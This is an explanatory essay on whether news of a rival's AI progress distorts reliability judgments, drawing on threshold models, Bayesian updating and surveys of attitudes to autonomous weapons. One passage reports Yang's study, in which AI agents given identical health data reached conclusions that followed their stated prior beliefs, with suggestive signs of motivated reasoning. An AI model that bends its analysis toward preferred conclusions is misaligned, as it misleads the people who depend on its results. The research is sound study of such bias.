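# Does competitive threat framing distort judgments of AI system reliability?

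## How a rival's progress can change a judgment about a technology

Competitive threat framing means presenting a technology as one that a rival is developing, deploying or ahead in. Officials and companies often present artificial intelligence (AI) this way. Political scientists, psychologists and economists have each studied some of the effects of such framing on audiences, most often whether it increases support. A narrower question is whether news of a rival's progress leads people to rate a technology as safer or more reliable than the evidence warrants.

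Suppose an official in a defence ministry must decide whether to approve an AI system that identifies incoming missiles. On Monday she reads the test report, estimates a 60 percent chance that the system will work as intended, and declines to approve it. On Tuesday a colleague from intelligence tells her that a rival state is fielding a similar system. On Wednesday she rereads the unchanged test report and signs the approval.

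Nobody can tell from her signature alone what led her to sign. She may still think her estimate of 60 percent is about right, but have decided that it is good enough now that there is a rival. She may have reasoned that the rival's engineers would be unlikely to deploy a system that kept failing, and raised her estimate. Or she may have wanted the system to be ready, and so read the pages on the failed trials more charitably the second time.

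The official's 60 percent is a *reliability judgment*, a person's estimate of how often a system will work as intended and without harmful error. Her signature shows *support*, a willingness to see the technology developed or used, which can change even if the reliability judgment does not. *Rational updating* means changing an estimate by as much as new information warrants. *Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence to favour a conclusion one wants to reach. A *distortion* is any change in a reliability judgment that the information in the frame does not justify. It can result from motivated reasoning or from an honest mistake about how much the news should change the estimate.

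"Framing" has a slightly unusual sense here. In the best-known framing experiment, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose differently between the same life-saving programmes depending on whether the description counted lives saved or lives lost. Both descriptions gave the same facts, so any difference in choice looked like an error. Much of the difficulty of this subject arises because a competitive threat frame adds a fact about what the rival is doing, and a sensible person may react to it.

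### The acceptance threshold

The lowest reliability at which a person would still choose to use a system is that person's *acceptance threshold*, and a little algebra shows how a rival can move it. To keep things simple, let the system either work or fail, and let p be the official's estimate of the chance that it works. Call the gain if it works G, the loss if it fails L, and the cost of going without it C. Using the system is then worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, while going without it is worth −C. Use is worthwhile when

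pG − (1 − p)L > −C

which rearranges to

p > (L − C)/(G + L).

If G = 1 and L = 3, a failure hurts three times as much as a success helps. While no rival has such a system, going without it does no harm (C = 0) and the threshold is 0.75. The official's estimate of 0.6 is below that, so she opposes the system. If a rival then fields one and the harm of going without it rises to C = 1, the threshold drops to 0.5. Her estimate is now above the threshold, so she supports the system, although none of her beliefs about it have changed.

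Doctors have used a formula of this kind for decades. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer devised it to determine how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, show how to derive the rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. If "the patient has the disease" is replaced with "the system works", B becomes G + C and H becomes L − C, which gives the formula above. C affects the threshold so strongly because the worse it is to go without the system, the more B rises, and H falls by the same amount.

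*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) includes another option, which is to order more tests before deciding when the probability of disease falls within a certain range. The official could likewise send the system back for another year of trials. If a year without the system now does more harm than it used to, more testing becomes less attractive, again without any change in her opinion of the system.

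A threat can also raise L, so it does not always lower the threshold. For example, a false alarm about incoming missiles may be embarrassing in quiet times but catastrophic during a standoff with a nuclear power. If the rival's arrival raises C from 0 to 1 and L from 3 to 7, the threshold is 6/8, the same as before.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes this kind of argument about nuclear weapons. States that trust their second-strike forces (the weapons that would survive an attack and allow retaliation) have little reason to accept less reliability in exchange for the speed and endurance AI offers, but states that feel vulnerable may be tempted to. Horowitz mentions North Korea and Pakistan as possible cases and suggests that Russian interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers fits the same logic, but calls the matter an empirical question.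 The argument can apply even if vulnerable and secure states judge the AI to be equally reliable.

Official documents sometimes state the trade-off openly. In the US Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026), the secretary tells commanders to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what people intend). The secretary accepts that the systems are imperfect but holds that doing without them would be worse, which is a claim about C. A later US strategy, for AI on warships and with Marine Corps units, adopts the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. A reader could think the claim wrong, or C wildly overestimated, without finding a distorted judgment of reliability in it. The January memorandum does make a reliability claim a few lines later,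 where it describes the leading AI models as becoming "smarter and more robust every day". Unlike the trade-off, that claim can be checked against test results.

### What a rival's decision is evidence of

In the threshold example, the official learned nothing about the system itself. But a rival's decision to field a similar system can be evidence about how reliable the technology is, because the rival has presumably tested its system and has something to lose if it fails.

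Bayes' rule determines how much such information should change the official's estimate. Her prior probability that the system is reliable is 0.6. Suppose she thinks the rival would field a system of this kind with probability 0.6 if the technology is reliable and 0.4 if it is not. The probability that it is reliable and the rival fields it is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the probability that it is unreliable and the rival fields it anyway is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Given that the rival did field it, the probability of reliability is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, so raising her estimate from 60 to 69 percent on this news is not an error.

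Now suppose the rival is in a rush and would field the system almost regardless, with probability 0.8 if it is reliable and 0.75 if it is not. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.48/(0.48 + 0.30), or about 0.62, that the system is reliable. The rival was more likely to field the system than in the first case, but its doing so is much weaker evidence of reliability. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for the careful rival and about 1.07 for the hasty one. A rival's progress therefore shows less about whether the technology works when the rival is more desperate to win the race.

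Both calculations also assume that the rival's system resembles the official's. If the two systems share only a name, or if the rival copied the design without testing it, the rival's decision to field its system is weaker evidence, or possibly no evidence at all.

Neither 0.69 nor 0.62 reaches the original threshold of 0.75, so the information alone would not have led her to sign. But if C, the loss from going without, also rises slightly, to 0.25, the threshold falls to just under 0.69. Her old estimate of 0.6 is still too low, but her updated estimate of about 0.69 is barely high enough. She approves only because both C and her estimate rose, and a survey that recorded only whether she approves could not show how much of the change came from each.

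### Haste at home

When the official learns of a race, she also learns something about her own side. The engineers and testers she relies on are subject to *race pressure*, the incentive to move faster or accept more risk because a competitor may get there first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether states could agree to hold off on building superintelligence, discusses the familiar worry about a race to the bottom, in which laboratories cut corners on safety to deploy sooner. If laboratories on her own side are doing this, the race should lower her estimate of their system's reliability.

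How far the official's estimate should fall again depends on how much likelier signs of haste in the home programme are if the system is unreliable than if it is reliable. Suppose she puts these probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4, and thinks the signs are independent of what the rival does once one knows whether the technology works. Combined with the news about the careful rival, the signs cancel it exactly, and her estimate returns to 0.6. Combined with the news about the hasty rival, they lower her estimate to about 0.52. Someone who becomes more confident in the technology after hearing that both sides are rushing therefore needs some other reason for that confidence.

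The memorandum gives possible examples of such signs. The Department of War lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with certification and contracting, and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. The department also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. On the other hand, the memorandum's theory is that quick fielding produces quick feedback, so early failures lead to better systems. Horowitz points out that militaries want their weapons to work, and that the difficulty of validating AI has itself slowed American adoption. And if the test report is honest and thorough, it already reflects any damage haste did to the system, so the official need only lower their estimate of reliability to account for what the testers had no time to try.

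### Telling a distortion from a reasonable change

If the official had raised her estimate from 60 to 90 percent, it would still be hard to infer that motivated reasoning was the cause. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, describe what they call an observational equivalence problem. A person who wants to keep a belief and a person who only wants to be accurate can reach the same opinion after seeing the same evidence, if the second trusts different sources. They study American disagreement over climate change, but the problem applies directly here. An official who thinks highly of the rival's engineers will raise her estimate a good deal, whether she reached that opinion by trying to be accurate or talked herself into it because she wanted the system approved.

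Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, distinguishes three claims by how much evidence each requires. To show a framing effect, it is enough that the conclusion changes while the data stay the same. Showing that the effect follows prior beliefs requires measuring those beliefs separately. Showing motivated reasoning requires a record of the analysis, with signs that the reasoner searched harder or changed methods when the results were unwelcome. Yang tested four AI agents in 1,800 runs. In one task, agents used 20,000 synthetic health records to judge whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The data stayed the same, but the exposure was labeled as alcohol, an unnamed "X" or COVID-19 vaccination. Agents found a harmful effect most often for alcohol and least often for the vaccine, in line with the beliefs they had expressed beforehand. Yang considers the evidence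 for prior-driven conclusions strong but the evidence for motivated reasoning only suggestive, even with a record of every command the agents ran, which is far more detail than surveys of people usually have.

Distortion can also arise without a motive. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, had 500 people guess which of two decks a computer had chosen, after seeing a card drawn from it. The share of each suit in the decks determined how informative the card was. Participants had no reason to prefer either deck, yet they treated a nearly worthless card as about twice as strong a signal as it was, and reacted too little to a highly informative one. The change from overreaction to underreaction came at signals that were right about 64 percent of the time.

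The hasty rival is a weak signal in this sense. If the curve that the economists fitted to their card-drawing data held for the official, she would raise her estimate by about 2.6 percentage points when the news justified 1.5. That distortion is small, but it could grow if she heard a new item of the same kind every week and overreacted to each. Ten independent items would justify an estimate of about 0.74, and ten overreactions would take her to about 0.82. Real news items about a rival mostly repeat one another, which makes the justified figure lower still. However, Augenblick and colleagues found that people react too little to the number of signals when several arrive together. This sort of error should exaggerate weak bad news as readily as weak good news, whereas motivated reasoning should favour one side, and researchers could look for that difference.

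Distortion is different from inaccuracy. Horowitz describes new technologies as passing through a period of overconfidence, then a "trust gap" in which people rate the technology below its real performance, and eventually something like calibration. In a trust gap, a distorted judgment can be the more accurate one. If the missile system works 80 percent of the time and fear of the rival raises an official's estimate from 60 percent to 80, her new estimate is correct. It is still distorted, because the fear would have raised it just as much if the system were worthless.

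### What a study would have to do

To show that competitive threat framing distorts reliability judgments, researchers have to randomly assign who hears about the rival and give everyone the same technical evidence, just as the official had the same report on both days. They have to ask people how reliable they think the system is, separately from whether they want it used. They then have to compare the change in that estimate with the change the frame warrants.

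Randomly assigning one detail of a scenario does not stop readers from inferring others from it. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018), Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey had 3,080 Americans read about a country building nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. Those who read "democracy" also concluded that the country was probably richer, more Christian and more likely to be a US ally, though the basic version of the text mentioned none of this. Telling readers to treat the case as abstract did not help. Stating background details reduced inferences about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. Similarly, a reader who learns that a rival is fielding an AI system may also infer that the technology is mature, or that the home programme has had more money and less time. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments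 Using Mediation* (2026), on surveys that vary many attributes at once, notes that most such studies still do not measure how one attribute changes beliefs about the others.

Dafoe and colleagues got their best results from a story in which something close to chance decided the outcome. A gunman shot at the president of a fragile democracy, who either survived or died, and the death led to a military coup. A version for AI might have the rival's parliament approve or reject deployment by one vote because a member's train was late. The rival's choice would then be almost no evidence of whether the technology works, so readers should barely change their estimate of its reliability, and any sizeable rise would be a distortion. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) relies on a similar idea, giving people messages from which a perfect Bayesian would learn nothing and checking whether they trust the welcome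 ones more.

Even when a study holds the technical evidence fixed, it can't show that readers' wishes changed their judgments if the frame also changes what they have reason to believe. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make this criticism of two standard designs, one that attributes the same message to a friendly or an unfriendly source and one that has the same research method reach a welcome or an unwelcome result. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, concludes that a test of motivated reasoning has to manipulate the motive itself. A study that doesn't could still find a distortion, but couldn't establish that wishing caused it. One way to manipulate the motive is payment, and *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) reports an experiment that pays more for some answers than others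 and tests whether beliefs drift from the Bayesian benchmark. Other experiments have looked at whether wanting a technology changes how people judge its risks.

Existing studies most often fail the requirement to measure reliability separately. Experiments on autonomous weapons, for example, use a frame close to the one needed but mainly measure support, and the threshold formula shows that support can change when only C changes. Asking people to rate the test report can't replace asking what they now believe, because people sometimes disparage a study and still change their minds because of it.

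Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, offer a usable model for comparing judgments with a benchmark. Their 501 participants rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true, then saw the word TRUE or FALSE for each, knowing that the word was right two times in three, and later rated the statements again. Someone who starts at 60 percent and sees TRUE should end at 75. If they end higher, they have updated too much, and the researchers could measure by how much. In a second study, they measured how informative people thought the signals were instead of setting a fixed accuracy.

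News about a rival comes with no such label, so a researcher would have to ask participants how likely the rival would be to field the system if it worked, and how likely if it did not. Those answers may also be distorted, because a person who wants the system approved has a motive to judge the rival careful. With the prior of 0.6, the probabilities used above justify estimates from 0.52 to 0.69, depending on who is rushing. If a group's average estimate rose to 0.65 after hearing about the rival, its members might have reasoned well or badly. Researchers could tell which only if their design established how much the news should have changed the estimate.

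## Autonomous weapons when a rival builds them first

Autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", select and attack targets without further human input once launched. Israel's Harpy, for example, detects enemy radars and dives into them, and the people who launched it can't call it off after it has found a target. Public opinion about these weapons is useful for studying the effects of competitive threat framing, because researchers have asked about them both with and without mentioning that someone else is developing them.

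Most people oppose autonomous weapons when nobody mentions a rival. *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) reports that in a December 2020 Ipsos survey of 28 countries, 62 percent of respondents opposed using the weapons, 21 percent supported it and 17 percent were unsure. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign that commissioned the poll, so it had an interest in the result, but the political scientist Charli Carpenter also found in 2013 that about 55 percent of adults in the United States were opposed.

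### Adding a rival to the question

In August 2018 Brookings, a think tank in Washington, asked 2,000 adult internet users, "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" Thirty percent said yes, 39 percent said no and 32 percent did not know. The next question added the clause "if we know adversaries already are developing them", and 45 percent said yes, 25 percent said no and 30 percent did not know.

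Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with AI and national security, found nearly the same shift seven years later in a survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39 percent of Americans supported the US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked them to consider other nations developing the weapons first, 53 percent were in favour and 32 percent against. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. The Axios headline names China, but Gallup's account of the question refers only to "other nations".

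Support therefore rose by 15 points in one poll and 14 in the other. The share of people with no opinion hardly changed, so the net gain came from opponents. That is a little surprising if people mainly treat a rival's weapons as evidence about whether the technology works, since such evidence should help the undecided most. But these are net figures, and some undecided people may have become supporters while a similar number of opponents became undecided.

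Neither poll is a clean experiment. Brookings lists its two questions one after the other and describes no random assignment. People who answer both can see which words changed and may take that as a hint to change their answer. In Gallup's poll, 87 percent of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades, so for many of them the idea that other countries might build AI weapons can't have been much of a surprise. If a reminder of something they already believed changed their answers, the effect is closer to framing in the traditional sense than to learning new information.

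Both polls measured only support, so their results can't distinguish a change in reliability judgments from a change in the acceptance threshold. Suppose people's estimates of how often an autonomous weapon will work are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and everyone requires at least 61 percent to support it. Then 39 percent support the weapon, as in Gallup's first question. Support would rise to 53 percent, as in the second, if people kept their estimates and lowered their threshold to 47 percent. It would rise just as much if they kept the threshold and raised their estimates by 14 points, which would probably be a distortion if a single clause about other nations caused it.

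### Rivals, armed groups and allies

Horowitz's argument about AI and vulnerable nuclear powers concerned governments. A decade earlier, Horowitz had studied the public in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), which compared Americans who answered a plain question about autonomous weapons with others who first read about the circumstances. In the plain version, 48 percent were opposed, 38 percent supportive and the rest unsure. These percentages are a poor guide to the whole country because they come from a convenience sample, but comparisons between the groups are more trustworthy.

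Support was higher among people who read that other countries were developing the weapons, and among those who read that violent non-state groups were. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, highlights this result. Horowitz later said in a lecture that once people hear that an adversary is building and deploying such weapons, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away" (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, The Colgate Maroon-News).

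DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) came closest to an up-to-date replication in *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 American respondents. They tested whether external threats still drive support for lethal autonomous weapons now that people are more familiar with AI and the world is less certain. People who perceived competition from other countries were more supportive, as were those who favoured AI in general, a strong military or American dominance. In the experimental part, support rose when respondents were told that rivals were already developing the weapons, and also when they were told that allies were.

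Fear alone does not easily explain why hearing about an ally's autonomous weapons would make Americans want their own, since a British or French weapon is no danger to them. They may be treating the ally's weapons as evidence that the technology works. An ally has presumably looked into that, and Americans might trust its findings more than a rival's. If so, some of the effect of rivals in the other studies may also be rational updating about the technology rather than distortion. Or Americans may have hesitated because the weapons were taboo, and feel less bound by the taboo once a respectable country has broken it.

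News that allies are building autonomous weapons may also bring the threat back by reminding her of a common enemy they are arming against. A country whose allies fight at machine speed may have more to lose by going without such weapons, which would lower the acceptance threshold even if she has no particular enemy in mind.

A militia's attempt to build an autonomous weapon is alarming, but it reveals almost nothing about whether an American system could tell a soldier from a farmer. An ally's work on such weapons is more informative and poses little threat. Yet Horowitz found that support rose in both cases. Fear and information may each have an effect. Support may also have risen because all these versions imply that the weapons are coming whatever the United States does. Someone who opposed them in the hope of keeping them out of the world has less reason to hold out once others are building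 them, and she could change her answer without changing her opinion of how well they work.

Comparing the sizes of the two effects would help separate the effect of the threat from that of the information a rival's progress contains. If news about a rival raised support by 12 points and news about an ally raised it by 9, for instance, the threat could explain only about 3 points, provided people regard the two countries' decisions as equally good evidence.

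DiGiuseppe and colleagues also found that competition from other countries made no difference to support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This is modest evidence that competition lowers the threshold for accepting the weapons rather than persuading people that they are safe. People who had come to believe the weapons were safe should see less need for limits, whereas people who wanted them despite thinking them dangerous could go on supporting limits. The evidence is only modest because a person might also want limits on the enemy's weapons because they work so well. Still, the researchers conclude that security concerns can "override" opposition to taboo weapons, which is a different claim from Horowitz's remark that the qualms go away. Someone whose objection has been overridden still holds it, and might support the programme while insisting on more testing,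 which someone who has stopped worrying would not do.

### Carpenter's objection

Horowitz's 2016 paper led to an argument with Carpenter about what surveys like this can show. The Martens Clause, which dates to the Hague Convention of 1899, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where the laws of war have gaps. Campaigners for a ban had cited public opposition to killer robots as evidence of those dictates. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to draw that conclusion, because opposition depended on context.

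Carpenter accepted that the answers depended on context but denied that this had any bearing on conscience. She argued that more people will of course support the weapons when told that they are needed and that they work, but that this measures when people will set aside a moral view for practical reasons. In a later comment, she wrote that Horowitz's survey asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions". She also thought the contexts were one-sided. Horowitz had told people about protecting American troops and about military effectiveness, but not about weapons that malfunctioned or killed civilians.

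In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had tested whether the arguments that politicians and campaigners are likely to make would change opinion, which required varying the wording. His plain question had reproduced Carpenter's finding of general opposition. He denied that the conditions all favoured the weapons, since he had told some respondents that they were no more effective than the alternatives. He conceded that he had told nobody they were definitely worse, but he expected that doing so would increase opposition and said it was worth testing.

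Carpenter seems to have the stronger argument on the legal question, at least if "conscience" means what people think is right and not what they would put up with. The two agree on the narrower question of whether framing changes support. Their exchange also shows a limit of the effectiveness conditions. If a researcher tells a respondent that the weapon is more effective, her estimate of its effectiveness is more or less what she was told. Her answer shows how much her support depends on performance, but not whether a rival's progress would have changed her estimate.

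People can support autonomous weapons without believing that they perform well. In the same lecture, according to The Colgate Maroon-News, Horowitz reported that people are more willing to deploy the weapons when asked about costs and benefits than when asked about morality, even if they have read that the weapons would be less effective than human forces. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, supporters asked to explain their answers mostly wrote about protecting their own side's forces, which even a fairly unreliable machine could do.

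### How much beliefs about error matter

Six years after that exchange, Rosendorf and colleagues (2023) ran a test close to the one Horowitz had left for later. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander has intelligence about a suspected training camp in a village and can attack it with either a drone that a human pilot controls remotely or one that chooses its own target. Respondents said which drone they would prefer the commander to use.

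Only 7 percent of participants who read nothing about error rates chose the autonomous drone. A second group read that both drones had been equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents in previous operations, and their odds of choosing the autonomous drone were twice as high. A third group read that the remotely controlled drone was somewhat more likely to make this mistake, and their odds were ten times those of the second group. A fourth group read that it was much more likely to do so, but their odds were only 1.24 times those of the third, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Applying these ratios one after another, starting from 7 percent, gives roughly 13, 61 and 66 percent choosing the autonomous drone.

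Being as accurate as a human pilot did not make people much more willing to choose the autonomous drone. Being slightly more accurate made them far more willing, and a larger advantage added little. We would expect this pattern if many people accepted the machine only when it performed slightly better than the human. On these rough figures, about a third of people would not choose the autonomous drone even if it were far more accurate.

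Rosendorf and colleagues also asked a separate sample of 300 Americans to read the same scenario, without the error rates, and estimate each drone's risk of misidentification. The average estimate was about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remotely controlled one. People who rated the autonomous drone as relatively less error-prone were more likely to choose it, but those who thought the two were about equal still tended to prefer the remotely controlled drone.

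These estimates are almost exactly the kind of reliability judgment at issue here, but unfortunately the scenario had no rival in it. The experiment does show how strongly beliefs about error can affect support. A slight difference in accuracy changed support by far more than the 14 or 15 points that pollsters got by mentioning other countries. The comparison is loose, because choosing between two drones for a strike that will happen anyway differs from deciding whether to develop a weapon. But it means that a rival's progress would not have to change people's estimates by much to account for the whole shift in the polls. A lower acceptance threshold could also account for it, and we can't tell from the size of the shift which explanation is right.

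Some people oppose autonomous weapons at any level of reliability. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, argue that attitudes to a new military technology may reflect doubts about its effectiveness as much as moral qualms. Using survey experiments in two waves of a large American election study, they sort people into four types. Two judge the weapons by their outcomes (operational or moral), one goes by moral instinct, and one is sceptical of technology. For someone in the instinct group who believes that a machine must never decide to kill, neither a better estimate of its error rate nor a rival's decision to build one is a reason to think it less wrong. The people a rival could sway are presumably mostly in the other groups. In a survey that Rosendorf and colleagues cite, 42 percent of opponents said they worried about technical malfunctions. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 66 percent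 of opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line. Some opponents evidently hold both objections, so a study that measured only their support could not show which one a rival had weakened.

### A more dangerous enemy

Much of the earlier American research described the enemy as terrorists, which may have made autonomous weapons look more acceptable. In *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore varied the enemy, either a terrorist group or an aggressive state, as well as the targeting risk, in a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk changed support similarly in all four countries, and the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the others.

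This result counts against the simple idea that the more formidable the enemy, the more people will favour whatever weapon is on offer. It does not show that rivals don't matter, because the aggressive state in the scenario is a target, and respondents were not told that it had autonomous weapons or was ahead in building them. The scenario also had no peaceful version for comparison, since terrorists are threatening as well. If news of a rival's weapons programme raises support and a change from terrorists to a hostile state does not, the important part of the news may be that somebody else has the weapon, which would fit the effect of allies.

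One other study, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025), measured belief in reliability directly. Its three experiments on a representative sample of Americans varied how the work was divided between human and machine. Participants separately reported their support for using force, their trust in the system's reliability, a more personal kind of trust, and how much blame the drone operator deserved when a mistake killed civilians. Moving from full human control to full machine control had little effect on trust in reliability, while personal trust and blame for the operator declined.

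This seems inconsistent with the estimates of the 300 people who thought that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target 55 percent of the time and the piloted one 37 percent. The difference may arise because Rosendorf and colleagues asked each person to estimate error rates for both drones, which encourages comparison, while someone who judges a single system has nothing to compare it with. The questions also differ, since a person can trust a drone to fly, aim and fire as designed and still doubt that it can recognise a civilian.

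Researchers can ask about reliability and support in the same survey and get different patterns of answers, as Zwald and colleagues did. If trust in reliability hardly changes when the description omits the human operator, a sentence about another country's programme might not change it much either. This is a guess, because a rival's progress is a different kind of information, and people might more easily connect it with whether the technology works.

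### People who fear AI and support its military use

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale. The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. People who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive of these uses, although the researchers had predicted they would be less supportive.

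With views of AI's benefits, attitudes to military force and several other things held constant, each extra point on the seven-point risk scale was associated with 0.10 points more support. Somebody at the top of the risk scale would be 0.6 points more supportive than an otherwise similar person at the bottom. The corresponding figure for AI's benefits is 2.7 points, so perceived risk is a minor influence at best, but it was expected to reduce support. The association was, if anything, more strongly positive for the fully autonomous weapon, even though one would expect worried people to be most reluctant when no human can catch a mistake.

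The acceptance threshold offers an explanation. A person who believes that AI could put millions out of work or escape human control thinks that it is powerful, so she has reason to fear that a rival's army will have it when her own doesn't. Because going without it seems so dangerous to her, she requires less reliability. She can think a military AI system is dangerous and still support it, and her belief that AI is dangerous can even be the reason. If instead people supported these systems because they had persuaded themselves that AI was safe, those who worried most should have supported them least. Jungherr and colleagues offer a similar interpretation, which they call a security dilemma logic, in which people who expect other states to develop military AI may conclude that their own state needs it too.

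This explanation goes well beyond what the survey measured. It concerns how often respondents expected the six military systems to fail and what failure rate they would tolerate, and the survey asked about neither. The four risk questions were about unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. A person could agree with all four and still be confident that a missile defence system would hit its target.

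Jungherr and colleagues also mention the possibility that people who score high on risk simply think AI is very important. Such people may expect large benefits and large dangers, and regard military use as part of the package. Another possible explanation is that some people tend to choose high numbers on any scale. A few thousand of them could produce a small positive association between almost any two sets of answers. This tendency can't fully explain the result, because people who agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were no more supportive across the six uses, but an association of 0.10 does not need a very strong cause.

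Some of the other results are hard to explain by threat. People with more faith in international rules were more supportive of military AI, by the same 0.10 points. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite, since people with little faith in the rules should feel less secure. Trust or distrust of China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries, even Taiwan and the United States. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, though only by about 0.05 points for each point of distrust. These four results are consistent with people responding to the rival they have reason to fear, but they came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance.

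Even a strong correlation would not show what causes what, because the survey questioned each person only once. Fear of AI may lead people to support military uses, news coverage of drones in Ukraine may produce both attitudes, or people who already support military uses may dwell on AI's dangers to justify that support. To show that a rival lowers the acceptance threshold, researchers would have to tell a random half of respondents about the rival and then ask all respondents what error rate they would accept.

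### The missing experiment

A brief search of preprints posted since 2024 found no experiment that randomly assigns news of a rival's progress and then measures how reliable people think their own side's system is, though one may exist in an older paper or as an item in a longer questionnaire. The experiments that vary the rival measure support instead, and the studies that measure reliability vary other factors. Asking a random half of respondents what error rate they expect would test the central question directly.

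Existing surveys come close to testing this. Gallup asked whether AI would improve or reduce "the safe and efficient use of military weapons", and more people said improve than reduce. Gallup could have tested for a change in belief by asking half of its sample that question before mentioning other nations' weapons and the other half afterwards. Any difference between the halves would have been only rough evidence, because "safe and efficient" combines two judgments and the answers don't include an estimate of how often a weapon fails.

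A better version would start from the drone survey by Rosendorf and colleagues. One group would read the scenario unchanged, another would also read that a rival is fielding a similar autonomous drone, and a third that an ally is. Everyone would then estimate the risk of misidentification by their own side's drone. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is a plausible guess, about 390 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. DiGiuseppe and colleagues had enough respondents for six such groups.

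Detecting small effects would require much larger samples, about 2,450 people per group for a 2-point difference. The card-drawing results imply a 2.6-point reaction to a hasty rival where 1.5 points were justified, and detecting that excess would take roughly 8,000 people per group. A null result from an ordinary survey would therefore rule out a distortion large enough that it could explain a 14-point jump in support, but would be little evidence against a slight one.

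The order of the questions also matters, because people who have just said they want a weapon may call it reliable to sound consistent. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, Rosendorf and colleagues asked half of the respondents to choose between two drones before comparing them on points such as military effectiveness and ethics, and asked the other half to compare them first. Varying the order would be useful here too. If news of a rival raised estimates of reliability only among people who had already declared their support, they would probably be justifying a choice they had made on other grounds. If it also raised estimates among people who had not yet chosen, the news would have changed the reliability judgment itself, and researchers could then ask how much of that change the news had warranted.

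## The AI race with China in American public opinion

Officials who talk about a race with China usually mean AI as a whole, not only weapons. In June 2018, the political scientists Zhang and Dafoe (2019, in *Artificial Intelligence*) tested whether arguments about that race would change what Americans wanted their government to do. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults for the study. They all first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, and that the United States and China were investing billions in AI for purposes such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda.

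A control group of 510 people read nothing more. People in a nationalist group also read that some military and technology leaders wanted much more government investment to stay ahead of China, and that a National Security Council official had described China in a leaked memo as "on a path to getting there first". The remaining two groups read a warning that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they did not fully understand or control, possibly causing catastrophic accidents. One group's warning ended with Elon Musk's remark that competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of World War Three". The other group's ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but could also do the world good if people managed it properly.

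Everyone then rated two statements on a five-point scale. The first was that the US should invest more in military AI "to make sure it doesn't fall behind China's", even if this might worsen the arms race. The second was that the US should "work hard to cooperate with China" to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Both statements measure support for a policy, not views about how well AI works.

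The messages changed opinion very little. In the control group, 49 percent agreed with more military investment, compared with 48 percent in the nationalist group and 50 percent in the Hawking group. Agreement with cooperation ranged from 46 percent in the nationalist group to 51 percent in the Hawking group. Only the warning with Musk's remark had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment.

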